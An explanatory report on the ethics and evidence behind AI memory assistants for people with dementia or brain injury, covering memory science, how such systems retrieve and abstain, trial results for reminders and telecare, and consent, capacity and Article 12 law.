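# Autonomy and consent when an AI assistant remembers for people with dementia or brain injury

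## What it means for an AI assistant to replace part of a person's memory

A memory assistant is an AI system that stores information about a person's life and uses it to answer their questions, remind them of things or guide them through a task. It usually runs on a phone or a pair of glasses, with a microphone and sometimes a camera. It is a convenience for a healthy user, but for someone with dementia or a brain injury it can act as a cognitive prosthesis, a device or service that partly replaces a mental ability the user has lost or is losing. Some developers, such as the makers of the CrossSense smart glasses, build specifically for these users. The people who most need such an assistant may be unable to check its answers and may forget that they agreed to use it.

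Joan is a hypothetical 76-year-old with early Alzheimer's disease who lives alone. On an ordinary Thursday, she sees her doctor at nine. By half past ten she knows that she went but not what the doctor said, so she asks her AI assistant, which answers that the doctor told her to halve one of her tablets from Monday. At eleven she asks whether she has taken this morning's pill, and it answers that she has. Just before noon she sees that she has laid the table for two and asks who is coming to lunch, and the assistant answers that her sister Ruth is.

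Joan hears all these answers in the same confident voice, but they rest on very different evidence. The doctor's advice comes from a recording of the appointment. The answer about the pill comes from a button that Joan pressed at eight, when a reminder sounded. The assistant only inferred that Ruth would come to lunch, because she has come on the last six Thursdays.

### Which kinds of memory fail

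Joan has lost only part of her memory. *Memory and Self*, an overview of the neuroscience, distinguishes five long-term memory systems, including procedural memory (how to ride a bicycle), semantic memory (facts and meanings) and episodic memory (particular events, such as this morning's appointment). In most patients with brain disease, memory loss mainly affects episodic memory. Early Alzheimer's disease fits this pattern. According to *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*, patients typically have trouble both encoding recent events (getting them into memory) and retrieving them. A photograph or a hint can help someone retrieve an event that was encoded. But if Joan never encoded the doctor's advice, no hint will bring it back, and the recording has to replace the memory instead of prompting it.

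People with mild Alzheimer's disease remember old facts about their own lives better than recent ones, as *A Longitudinal Study of Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory* reports, though they lose the old facts too as the disease advances. Joan still knows that Ruth is her sister and lives in the next town, so she would notice if the assistant got that wrong. In a few years she may not. She will probably become less able to catch errors at the same time as she starts asking more questions.

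Remembering to take the pill depends on another ability, prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. *Time-Based and Event-Based Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Disease* (Román-Caballero and Mioni, 2023) splits it into two parts: keeping hold of the intention, and bringing it to mind at the right moment without a prompt. The paper pooled 46 studies with 4,668 participants. People with Alzheimer's disease scored on average 1.45 standard deviations below healthy older adults; if scores follow a bell curve, the average patient did worse than about 93% of the healthy group. In mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact, the gap was 0.89 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger deficits, a sign of publication bias, so the true gaps may be somewhat narrower.

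A reminder at eight o'clock prompts Joan to take her medication, which her prospective memory no longer does. It doesn't help her know at eleven whether she took it, because that requires remembering a past event. Someone who has trouble with both kinds of memory can miss a dose or take it twice.

Acquired brain injury (damage after birth, for example from an accident or a stroke) is less predictable. In *The Effect of Traumatic Brain Injury on Memory*, Abdul Razak, Denis and colleagues (2024) describe effects on short-term, working and long-term memory. They think it is hard to predict which kind of long-term memory will suffer because the damage is so diffuse. One person may forget facts but still remember events. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* reports that 20–50% of stroke survivors have memory problems and 41% have prospective memory problems. An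 assistant that suits Joan might be of little use to a 30-year-old man who, after a car crash, remembers his appointments well enough but cannot keep three steps of a recipe in mind.

### Why the course of the condition matters for consent

*Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease* contrasts acute brain injury with the progressive and fairly uniform decline of Alzheimer's disease. This difference changes what it means to consent to a memory assistant. Joan will be living with this year's decision when she is less able to understand it, object to it or switch the assistant off, but she has time beforehand to say what she wants to happen later. The man injured in a car crash had no warning. He may first hear of a memory assistant when he already cannot follow the explanation, and someone else may decide for him.

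Some of his abilities may then come back. Loizidou, Christoforou and Constantinidou (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in cognitive ability following traumatic brain injury*, combined 21 studies of 972 people, most of them with moderate or severe injuries, and found a small average improvement in memory, about a third of a standard deviation. The gains came mainly early. In comparisons that began more than a year after the injury, scores were stable but lower than those of healthy people. So a decision made in month two, by him or a relative, is worth reconsidering in month twelve. After that, he can probably review the arrangement every year with much the same abilities and the same help, which Joan cannot count on.

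Memory that is stable on average can still change in individual survivors. In one group of 48 survivors that Loizidou and colleagues cite, memory got worse in 41% and better in 14% between 12 and 30 months after the injury. In *Post-traumatic cognitive decline and neurodegenerative disease*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe four courses after a traumatic injury: apparent recovery, a stable deficit, a plateau followed by new decline, and decline from the start. Nobody has validated these categories or measured how common each one is.

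Mild cognitive impairment is even harder to plan around. Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, pooled 380 cases from the Japanese town of Hisayama. Five years after the diagnosis, 31.3% had normal cognition again, 26.8% still had mild cognitive impairment, 27.9% had dementia and 14.0% had died. Of the people who had returned to normal by one survey, about half were still normal five years later. A consent plan that assumes either steady decline or no decline would be wrong for many of these people.

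### How a memory assistant works

*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-based prototype in enough detail to trace how it would process a single recorded sentence, such as one about Joan's appointment.

Joan's phone records the conversation and uploads the audio. Speech recognition turns it into text, and another program identifies who was speaking, because a doctor's instruction should carry more weight than a passer-by's remark. A language model then picks out anything Joan may need later, such as a task, a date, an instruction, a name, a decision or the place where she put something. The system discards greetings and small talk. The model writes a short summary of each remaining item, and the system stores it with the original words, the speaker, the time and a pointer back to the transcript. The pointer provides the provenance of a later answer, which is the link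 from that answer to the recording or entry it came from. The record is everything the assistant has stored, including recordings, transcripts and summaries.

When Joan asks what the doctor said, the system ranks the stored items in several ways: by shared words, by similarity of meaning, by links to the people or things in her question, and by how recent or nearby they are. Each ranking gives an item 1/(60 + its rank) points, and the system adds these up. An item that comes first for meaning and third for shared words gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, roughly twice the score for a single first place. The system gives the few highest-scoring items to a language model with instructions to answer only from them. If they don't contain the answer, the model should abstain by replying that the memory is not available. The design needs abstention because a ranking always has a top item, even when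 Joan asks about a conversation that never took place.

The prototype can also speak a cue without being asked, but only if the current conversation yields a clear question, the record contains something relevant, and the cue would not repeat what someone has just said or say another person's private words aloud.

Other designs store more than events. *LightMem-Ego* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for phones and AI glasses that takes in video as well as sound, and draws general conclusions about the user's routines, preferences and relationships. An assistant built this way could answer Joan's question about lunch without anyone having told it anything.

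Little is known about how often such answers are right. Jawaid and colleagues had not yet measured the accuracy of their system's answers or refusals. Chen and colleagues asked their system nine questions about conversations, and it answered three correctly. The relevant passage was among the top five search results for five questions, so at least two answers were wrong even though the search had worked. Nine questions are too few to establish an error rate, and better systems may do far better. But the whole test drew on about 46 minutes of video, while Joan's record would cover months.

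### How it differs from a notebook or a reminder

Joan could have taken a notebook to the appointment, but Jawaid and colleagues point out that she would have had to notice that something mattered, interrupt what she was doing and write it down accurately, all while listening. Automatic recording removes those demands, which is the best argument for it. Still, a notebook has advantages. Joan would have written it herself, so she would recognise the handwriting, the entries would reflect what she understood at the time, and she could see where she had written nothing. Philosophers who argue that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind tend to picture an owner who wrote the entries. Joan didn't write the assistant's record, and it contains much that she has never seen.

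A plain reminder does less than either, since it only sounds at eight. The problem arises when software treats the pressed button as proof that Joan swallowed the pill. Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, worked on this problem with two people who had cared for relatives with dementia. Their advice was to ask about something the person can see, such as how many pills are left in the morning box, because "Did you take your medication?" relies on the person's failing memory. The idea is sensible but has little evidence behind it so far. The researchers tested their system on 64 old reminders with simulated answers, left out medication reminders for safety, and had nobody with dementia use it. Even so, the idea suggests a better answer for Joan at eleven, which is to tell her that she pressed the button at eight and that the pillbox will show whether she took the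 pill.

Joan has no pillbox to look at when she wants to check the doctor's advice, and the memory she would check the answer against is the one that failed. She can ask for the transcript passage behind the answer, but the passage will contain the same mistake if the assistant misheard the doctor. In transcripts of public recordings of people reading aloud, Jawaid and colleagues found a word error rate of 5.7% in clear conditions and 10% with a slight echo, as in an ordinary room. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. A misheard dose looks like any other dose, so Joan would have to suspect a mistake and listen to the audio to find it. Mendes, Ribaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition as a tool to differentiate cognitively unimpaired from impaired subjects*, note recent studies suggesting that people with mild cognitive impairment overestimate how well their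 own minds are working.

People also interpret things for Joan. If Ruth had come to the appointment, she would have given a summary too, with her own mistakes and omissions. But Joan knows that Ruth worries and has never liked this doctor, and she has had decades of practice in allowing for that. She has no such practice with the assistant, whose guess about lunch sounds exactly like its report of the doctor's words. It would help if the assistant said "Ruth usually comes on Thursdays" instead of "Ruth is coming", because Joan could then see that she might want to ring and ask.

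### Two senses of autonomy

Whether the assistant leaves Joan more or less in charge of her life depends partly on what autonomy means. In medical ethics it usually means self-government. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* (Ko and Cho, 2026) summarises it as a right to self-rule, free from controlling interference by others. By that standard, the assistant can support Joan's autonomy by telling her what the doctor advised, so that she can decide what to do about it without having to ask Ruth. It can also undermine her autonomy, for instance if it leaves out an option the doctor mentioned, or if a relative has set it up to steer her.

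In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) thinks this standard is too demanding for people with dementia. If autonomy requires people to identify with their own desires and act on them, Joan seems less autonomous with every year of the disease. Kropf prefers relational autonomy, the view that people form their values and live by them through their relationships. Family and friends who know what Joan cares about can then help uphold her values when she can no longer express them. They must base decisions on her values, not their own interests, and be able to justify those decisions to others.

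The weak point is that Joan's values can be hard to tell from Ruth's. Ruth may sincerely believe that Joan always put safety first, even though it was Ruth who did. In early Alzheimer's disease, someone can often ask Joan instead of relying on Ruth's view. While Joan can still take part in decisions, relational autonomy is better used to explain how others can help her decide than to justify deciding for her.

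Kropf argues that robots can support relational autonomy to some extent in the early stages of dementia. A memory assistant might too, for example by reminding Joan what she said last month about staying in her house. Preferences that the assistant infers from her habits are less reliable. The record may show that Joan eats at home every day, but she may do so because the stairs frighten her rather than because she values eating at home. Software also can't answer for a decision in the way that Kropf expects a relative to, so if the assistant acts on what Joan supposedly wants, a person has to take responsibility for that.

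### Consent and capacity

Consent is voluntary agreement to something specific by a person who understands what it involves. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Assessors usually check whether the person understands the information, appreciates that it applies to them, can reason about the options and can express a choice, though legal tests differ between countries. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises.

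Suppose the company behind Joan's assistant offers an update that would record her phone calls. Ruth raises it on Thursday at five, when Joan is tired. Joan forgets the beginning of the explanation before Ruth reaches the end, and says yes, whatever Ruth thinks best. No court has taken away Joan's right to decide, so she has legal capacity. However, she lacks decision-making capacity for this choice at this hour, so her yes is assent (agreement in words or behaviour) but not valid consent. She can still make other decisions at that hour, such as choosing between soup and an omelette.

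On Friday morning Ruth tries again, with a single page and a couple of examples, and Joan understands. She refuses the update because her friend Margaret tells her things on the phone that are nobody else's business. This time Joan has the capacity to make the decision, so the update should stay off even though she has forgotten the conversation by Saturday.

### The decisions somebody has to make

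Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, ask who curates the content of a "digital memory" system, how consent continues as capacity changes, and how people correct its errors. Joan's case raises these questions and several more. Before anyone switches the assistant on, somebody has to decide:

- whether it is likely to help her, given the kinds of memory that have failed, or whether a pillbox and a wall calendar would do as well;
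- who makes that choice, and who helps Joan if she makes it herself;
- what she needs to understand before she agrees, and how to explain it;
- whose voices the microphone may pick up, and who besides Joan may look at the record.

Other decisions come up only once she is using it:

- when to ask her again, and what to treat as a sign that she wants to stop;
- how the assistant should answer when the record is silent, or contradicts what Joan or Ruth remembers;
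- what it should tell her if she asks when her husband, who died four years ago, will be home;
- when it should interrupt her, delay something she is about to do, or telephone someone;
- who keeps it running and pays for it, and what happens to the record, and to Joan's routines, if the company closes or she has had enough.

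## What trials show about whether memory aids help

Before Joan agrees to a memory assistant, someone should tell her what it is likely to do for her. "It helps" can mean four things: she may remember more of her tasks, such as taking pills and keeping appointments; have a better quality of life; live at home for longer; or have more control over her life, meaning that she decides more of what happens to her. One of these can improve without the others. For example, if Ruth sets up reminders for services at a church that Joan left years ago, Joan will miss fewer services but have less control over her Sundays.

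There is good evidence that reminders improve the first outcome, at least after brain injury. The evidence on the other three is much weaker, and so far there is little evidence of any kind on AI assistants.

### Pagers and text messages after brain injury

NeuroPage is a pager that sounds or vibrates and shows a message at a set time. Someone else programs it, so the user has little to learn. *Google Calendar* (Baldwin and Powell, 2014) lists eight studies of NeuroPage, and all eight reported that people completed more of their target tasks with the pager than before.

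The main trial, from 2001, enrolled 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had a traumatic head injury or had survived a stroke. Everyone spent two weeks without a pager. The researchers then gave pagers to one randomly chosen group while the other group waited another seven weeks, to show any improvement from time alone. More than 80% of the people who completed the trial did significantly better at everyday activities with the pager than without it. Most of them were still doing better seven weeks after returning it.

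That 80% excludes anyone who dropped out. Waiting is also a weak comparison, since people may try harder once someone has given them a device and taken an interest in them. *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018) used a better comparison. Its 38 participants, whose disease often affects memory, each spent one period receiving reminders by text and another receiving texts about things like news and sport. They forgot 9% of the items in their diaries with the reminders and 31% with the other texts, and they were less distressed with the reminders. But their scores on an everyday memory questionnaire barely differed, which suggests that the reminders helped them complete particular tasks without improving memory in general. The trial was small and relied on people with memory problems to report their own forgetting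 by post.

Some people need the aid only for a while. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2007) compares the people with traumatic injuries in the main NeuroPage trial with 36 stroke survivors. The pager helped both groups, but after returning it, the people with traumatic injuries kept their gains while the stroke survivors returned to their starting level. The stroke survivors were older, more recently injured and worse at executive function, which covers planning and organising. Among the people with traumatic injuries, those with poorer executive function were also less likely to keep the benefit. Perhaps a few weeks of prompts are enough for some people to form a routine they can continue without them. Others will need the service for as long as they want the benefit, and they should know that before they start.

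An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues in *AppReminders* (2023), found that prompting devices improved memory performance by 1.27 standard deviations compared with usual practice or a paper diary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a device did better than about 90% of people without one. This is a very large effect, but it comes from only 147 people, and an average doesn't show which people the devices didn't help. Baldwin and Powell describe a study of text alerts in which two people with mild to moderate memory problems benefited, while three with more severe memory and planning problems did not.

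### A man who refused every memory aid

Baldwin and Powell's own study was of one man, JA, a 43-year-old who had suffered a severe brain injury in an assault six months before his referral. He scored below 99% of people on a test of learning a list of words. He knew his memory was bad but refused diaries, calendars and sticky notes because he was sure people would think less of him if they saw him using them.

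The researchers responded to this by working out with JA and his wife what would make an aid acceptable, rather than by treating it as a lack of insight. He had to feel comfortable with the aid, and it had to be discreet, easy to carry, and able to tell him what to do rather than just beep. It also had to involve no handwriting and no extra cost. Only Google Calendar, which sent text messages to the ordinary mobile phone he already owned, met all the requirements.

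For six weeks, JA's wife recorded how often he forgot medical appointments, rehabilitation sessions and visits to the mosque. The couple had chosen these because forgetting them caused the most trouble. After a week of training, he received up to five alerts for each event over another six weeks. The study also tracked three kinds of forgetting that the alerts did not target: losing his keys, missing social events and failing to pass on messages. If these had also improved, natural recovery might have explained all of the improvement.

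Baldwin and Powell's main result was a "90% improvement", which is the share of comparisons in which a week with alerts was better than a week without. It doesn't measure how much less JA forgot. They compared each of the six weeks before the alerts with each of the six weeks after they began, and the later week was better in 32.5 of the 36 pairs, counting a tie as half. In the one bad week with alerts, JA forgot a third of his events because he had mislaid his phone. Two of the three comparison behaviours did not improve. The third improved because JA had decided on his own to keep his keys in a fixed place.

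The study's main weakness, besides having only one participant, is that JA's wife kept the records and knew when the alerts had started. The researcher also asked about coming events every week and entered them all in the calendar. JA had eight weeks of training in how to enter events himself, but he did so only in the training week. The study therefore tested a calendar together with a conscientious person who ran it. Two months later, JA came to a review meeting unprompted and said he was still using the calendar.

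JA's refusal is probably the most useful part of the study. A clinic that recorded only "declined memory aid" would have missed that he objected to being seen with one. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Smart glasses with a camera might help JA remember far more than text messages did, but he might never wear them outside the house.

### Why people left the AppReminders trial

Jamieson and colleagues tested whether a larger trial of reminder apps was feasible. They compared Google Calendar with ApplTree, an app for people with brain injury that splits setting a reminder into small steps and regularly prompts users to check whether they need to set one. Clinics in Scotland considered 285 people, of whom 150 met the criteria. The clinics referred 63 of these, 39 enrolled and the researchers randomised 29. Only 21 went on to have a lesson in using an app. Two failed the test at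 the end of the lesson, and the other 19 completed the trial.

Their memory scores averaged 60% both before and after. The score combined a log of everyday tasks with a request to send four text messages a day. The difference between the apps was about 3 percentage points in favour of ApplTree, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7 points worse to 14 points better, so a useful difference in either direction is still possible.

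This is weak evidence against reminder apps, because the trial had no group without an app and the log itself may have worked as a memory aid. Participants wrote down their tasks, checked the list every day and discussed it with a researcher every week. They scored 86% on the logged tasks before they had an app, which left little room to improve. The ApplTree group's score on the log alone rose from 80% to 93%, while the Google Calendar group's stayed at 93%. But the difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers also gave credit for remembering without a prompt from another person.

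People with brain injury who dropped out of Jamieson and colleagues' trial seem to have left because of its paperwork more than the reminder apps. Of the 39 who enrolled, ten left before they were given an app, and seven of those ten blamed the logs, texts and weekly calls. Another seven withdrew or became unreachable between randomisation and the lesson. Everyone who got past the lesson stayed to the end. Keeping up with the paperwork is itself a test of memory and organisation, so the people who remained may have been unusually motivated or able, as Jamieson and colleagues acknowledge. Their results may not hold for someone who couldn't have kept the log.

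How people used the apps after the lesson is better evidence about the apps themselves. Fourteen of the 19 people used their app at least once in each of the three follow-up weeks, and two never used theirs. Some forgot to enter reminders. Others already had a system that worked, or had little to be reminded of during the pandemic lockdowns. One man was delighted with his app. It kept prompting him to set reminders, so he set one for his seizure medication, took the medication on time and reported fewer seizures.

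An AI assistant that picks up appointments from conversation could help people who forget to enter them, but not someone who is already happy with a good wall calendar. In an earlier survey that Jamieson and colleagues cite, 79% of 81 people with brain injury used a paper calendar and 38% used phone reminders. For many people, then, the fair comparison is between an assistant and paper. In a randomised crossover trial with 12 participants that Baldwin and Powell describe, Google Calendar worked better than a paper diary, though the diary also helped.

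### Reminders and picture review in dementia

These results may not apply to Joan, because most of the people in the trials had injuries that were stable or improving. Joan will find it harder each year to learn a new device, and a message reading "dentist at ten" will help only while she can still remember it long enough to find her coat. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* (Meiland, Innes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research on technology for people with dementia living at home and concluded that the reported benefits rested mainly on low-quality studies. In one of the studies, 42 people with dementia and carers found an electronic "Day Navigator" mostly easy to use, but the test was too short to show whether it was useful. In another, the users of a stove safety timer had hardly any part in choosing it, and some problems arose because people did not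 fully understand how it worked.

A registered trial, NCT06444841, compares paper with smartphone memory supports, which is close to the choice Joan faces. Comparing the two guards against crediting a phone with a benefit that any well-kept list would bring.

SenseCam is a wearable camera that takes photographs automatically through the day. The wearer looks through them later to help remember what happened, so the camera supports episodic memory, whereas a reminder supports prospective memory. A good result for a pager is therefore not evidence that SenseCam works. A photograph of the doctor's waiting room may help Joan remember the conversation that followed, if she encoded it, or she may only learn from it that she was in a waiting room. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask about details that are not in the pictures. Knowing where she has been may still be useful, even without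 the feeling of remembering it, but a rise in the number of events she can describe would not by itself show that her memories had returned.

Baldwin and Powell thought that taking pictures with a phone might be more socially acceptable than wearing a SenseCam. JA would surely have agreed.

### Whether technology keeps people with dementia at home

The largest trial here, ATTILA (Assistive Technology and Telecare to maintain Independent Living At home), tested whether telecare helps people with dementia live at home longer, which is the outcome many families care about most. *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* (Leroi, Woolham and colleagues, 2013) describes the plan for the trial. English councils were already spending money on assistive technology and telecare (sensors and alarms that can alert a call centre), hoping to delay moves into care homes and relieve carers. The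 evidence that this would work came mostly from interviews and from studies without a comparison group.

*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results of a trial that randomised 495 people in England who had dementia or probably had it. After a professional assessed each person's needs, half were to receive whatever equipment the professional recommended, and the other half only basic items such as a smoke detector and a pendant alarm.

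The full package did not significantly delay entry to residential care. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the two groups moved into care, was 0.84, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with anything from a 37% lower rate to a 12% higher one. The unadjusted ratio was more favourable, at about 0.75, but by chance the group with the full package had started out less disabled. The trial's full report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), gives the median time outside a care home as 127 weeks with the full package and 128 weeks with the basic one. The trial was probably big enough to detect a large benefit but could have missed a modest one.

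Fewer people in the full-package group moved because they could no longer manage everyday activities (14 against 29), but more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4). Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made people more aware of danger, which is plausible, though the numbers are small. A family alerted to every night-time trip to the kitchen could decide that their mother can't live alone, even if she has been making tea at three in the morning for years without harm.

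Quality of life did not improve, and by the participants' own ratings it may have got worse. Over two years the full-package group had 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years, a measure in which one year in full health counts as 1, so the difference equals about 38 days of full health. Carers' ratings of the same people showed no difference. Many of the participants' own ratings were missing, and the change from the start of the trial did not differ between the groups, so the result is a reason for caution but does not prove harm. Researchers who spent time with people at home saw the technology avert some crises, but also disrupt daily life and sometimes replace face-to-face contact.

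*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) found no significant differences for carers either, whether in burden, depression or anxiety, after 12 or 24 weeks. Their average burden was only mild to moderate at the start, which left less room for improvement. Davies and colleagues did not analyse the later data because about half the carers had dropped out by the end of the second year, so any longer-term effect on carers remains unknown.

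These results are less relevant to a memory assistant than they first seem. Only 160 of the 888 devices in the full-package group were reminders or prompts, and none of the equipment was meant to answer questions about the user's day. The equipment was also poorly matched to people's needs. According to Gathercole and colleagues, 62% of the devices addressed needs that the assessment had not identified, and 53% of the recommended devices had not arrived by week 24. One could fairly argue that ATTILA tested a badly run service, but Joan would get her assistant from a real service too, and a formal assessment evidently didn't ensure that people got what they needed. ATTILA is strong evidence against promising Joan that technology will keep her at home, but weak evidence about what a well-chosen assistant would do.

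### CrossSense and other AI systems

In March 2026 the CrossSense smart glasses won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia, a competition for technology that helps people with early dementia live independently. The Alzheimer's Society's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion* describes an assistant called Wispy, which identifies everyday objects, learns how the user likes to do things and guides them through activities such as making tea. The announcement is useful for learning what the glasses are meant to do, but it is poor evidence of whether they work because the society helps fund the prize.

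One figure reported for the glasses is a rise in object recognition from 46% to 82%. To judge whether that is a reason to buy them, a reader would need to know how many people took part, whether the system had already learned the objects, and what happened when the glasses came off. A gain that exists only while the glasses are on may still be a good result for a prosthesis, as it is for spectacles. But recognising a kettle doesn't show that the glasses would help someone remember this morning's appointment, much less live at home for another year.

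The prize funded a University of Sussex study of smart glasses, which was advertised on Join Dementia Research, a British service that matches volunteers with studies. Two researchers would visit each participant at home for a single session of up to two hours, in which the participant would answer questionnaires and do tasks with and without the glasses. This design can show whether the glasses help with a task during the session, but the session is too short to show whether they improve quality of life or whether the person will still be wearing them in a month. The study was also limited to people aged 75 and under, so Joan would have been a year too old. A home pilot of CrossSense, due in late 2026, would be better for measuring effects on daily life, provided it follows people for long enough and counts those who stop using it.

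A team at the London School of Economics evaluated the five finalists for the judges. In *Innovation by Design* (De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), their review of the competition, they call real-life use the most pressing question. Products that seem simple to their developers can still be too hard for people with dementia or their carers. Even careful designs assume some digital skill and mental ability, or a relative on hand to help. The prize was not designed to settle whether the benefits last. These doubts apply to all the finalists and fit the results of the earlier trials well. JA's calendar worked while a researcher filled it in, and much of the equipment recommended in ATTILA never reached the home.

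The University of California, Davis has a trial of an AI-assisted medication device. Medication is well suited to a trial because researchers can count pills. But even if participants took every pill correctly, that wouldn't show how well an assistant answers questions about the past. None of the trials in this section tested whether an AI system can reliably tell someone like Joan what her doctor said.

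### Control over one's own life

Researchers have made at least one serious attempt to measure each of tasks remembered, quality of life and time at home, but they have done very little to measure people's control over their own lives. The closest measure is a questionnaire that JA completed before and after his study, on which his belief that he could control his memory problems rose from 16 to 22 out of 24. That is encouraging, but it concerns control over his memory rather than his life, and it comes from one man, whose liking for the researchers may have influenced his answers.

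Studies often treat independence as a stand-in for control. JA relied less on his wife, which understandably pleased them both. But someone who relies less on another person may rely more on a device, and who has more control then depends on who chose the reminders and who can change them. JA chose which events mattered and how far ahead each alert would arrive. If someone else had sent him the same number of alerts about things he didn't care about, the percentage of tasks he remembered might have been just as high.

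Researchers could fairly easily measure control more directly. They could record whether the person chose the reminders, whether they can cancel one, and how often they make a decision they would otherwise have left to a relative. They could also ask the person how much control they feel they have, and keep that answer separate from the carer's, because people with dementia and their carers reported quality of life differently in the ATTILA trial.

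### What to promise Joan

Timed reminders will probably help the man who was in a car crash do more of the things he means to do, particularly if he picks them himself and the device suits him. They probably won't improve his memory in general, and the benefit may or may not continue after he stops using the device.

Joan can be told that reminders are worth trying, but that the evidence for them is weaker in dementia than in brain injury. Nobody should tell her that the assistant will make her happier or keep her out of a care home. There is also no trustworthy figure yet for how often its answers about her day will be right.

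The trials can't settle what will happen to one person, so Joan and Ruth could run a small test of their own, much as JA and his wife did. They would pick a few tasks that Joan cares about, count how often she does them over some weeks with a paper calendar, and then count again with the assistant. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Joan's disease may get worse during the test and hide a real benefit, while someone recovering from an injury may improve anyway, making the device seem to help. Switching between paper and the assistant every fortnight would help with both problems. It works less well for people who keep a routine after the prompts stop, as many did in the NeuroPage trial, because they will also do well in the weeks without the device. The AppReminders trial suggests that if the counting becomes a burden, Joan will give up on the test before she can judge the assistant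 fairly, so three tasks and a tick on the calendar are probably enough.

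## Who has the right to decide

Suppose Joan and Ruth's test shows that the assistant helps Joan take more of her pills and keep more of her appointments than the paper calendar does. Ruth wants her to keep the assistant, but Joan is tired of having a voice in her kitchen and would rather have the calendar. The test results can't settle whose view should prevail, because that is a question of law. In most countries, Joan's choice stands as long as she has the capacity to make it. Countries differ over how much help she should get before anyone concludes that she lacks capacity, and over what happens after that.

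### Article 12 and the UN committee

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, in every area of life. Governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. Governments must also provide safeguards to ensure that any measure affecting legal capacity respects the person's rights, will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, suits the person's circumstances, lasts as short a time as possible and is regularly and independently reviewed.

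The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities doesn't explicitly state whether anyone may ever decide for a disabled adult. The UN committee that monitors it concludes in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that nobody may. It reasons that people have legal capacity because they are human, so poor decision-making skills don't justify taking it away. In its view, a law may not remove legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because the person's choice seems likely to turn out badly, or because the person fails a functional test, which asks whether they can understand and weigh the relevant information. Most modern capacity laws rely on the functional test. The committee objects that this test discriminates against disabled people in practice and assumes that assessors can judge how another person's mind works.

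The committee wants support to replace substitute decision-making. Support can come from trusted people the person has chosen, plain documents, help with communication, or planning ahead. Nobody should be refused support because they need a lot of it, and the person can turn it down or change supporters at any time. If nobody can establish what the person wants, even after significant efforts, others must act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. In a few years Joan may be unable to say whether she wants the assistant. A best-interests decision could then depend on whether she would be safer with it. Under the committee's standard, her old dislike of being recorded would count for more.

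That standard is hard to apply when a person's will and preferences conflict. Joan may have wanted for years to stay in her own house, but now refuse the reminders that make it possible. The general comment doesn't explain which should take priority.

General comments are influential but do not bind governments. When Australia and Canada ratified the treaty, both declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The committee has not softened its position, and in 2025 it again relied on the general comment when it criticised North Korea's guardianship rules (International Disability Alliance, *Article 12 CRPD*, 2025).

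### When support is not enough

One objection is that some people cannot decide even with excellent support. Someone with delirium or in the last stage of dementia may have no view about a memory assistant that a supporter could draw out. The committee answers that decisions should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. But someone has to make that interpretation and act on it, and critics reply that this is still substitute decision-making.

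What Ruth's role is called affects who has to answer for the decision. If she signs as the substitute, a court can ask her to justify what she did. If she signs as a supporter, the paperwork shows that Joan decided. The committee partly addresses this worry because it wants other people to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. That safeguard helps less when the person has a clear preference that rests on a mistake. For example, Joan might one day refuse her tablets because she believes it is 1985 and she has never been ill.

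The medical ethicists Scholten, Gather and Vollmann defend a combined model. The person first gets whatever support might enable her to decide, and her capacity is assessed only with that support in place. If she has capacity, her decision stands; otherwise another person decides, guided as far as possible by what she said in advance or is known to value. They argue that a functional test of capacity need not discriminate, because it concerns abilities that anyone might lack. The test can also protect people from a supporter who passes off his own choice as theirs.

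Many laws don't fully fit that defence. Under English law, for example, a person lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Joan could therefore lose the right to choose a pension because she can't follow the explanation, while a healthy man who can't follow it either would keep that right. Doctors also disagree about whether the same patient has capacity. Even so, the combined model looks more workable for dementia than a complete ban on substitute decision-making, since it leaves someone openly responsible for decisions that Joan can't make. The committee's criticism is most useful as a warning against testing people's capacity before anyone has properly tried to help them.

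### England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* comes close to the combined model. It starts from five principles. Adults are presumed to have capacity unless someone shows otherwise, and nobody may conclude that they lack it before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. Anything done for someone who lacks capacity must be in their best interests, and whoever acts for them must consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

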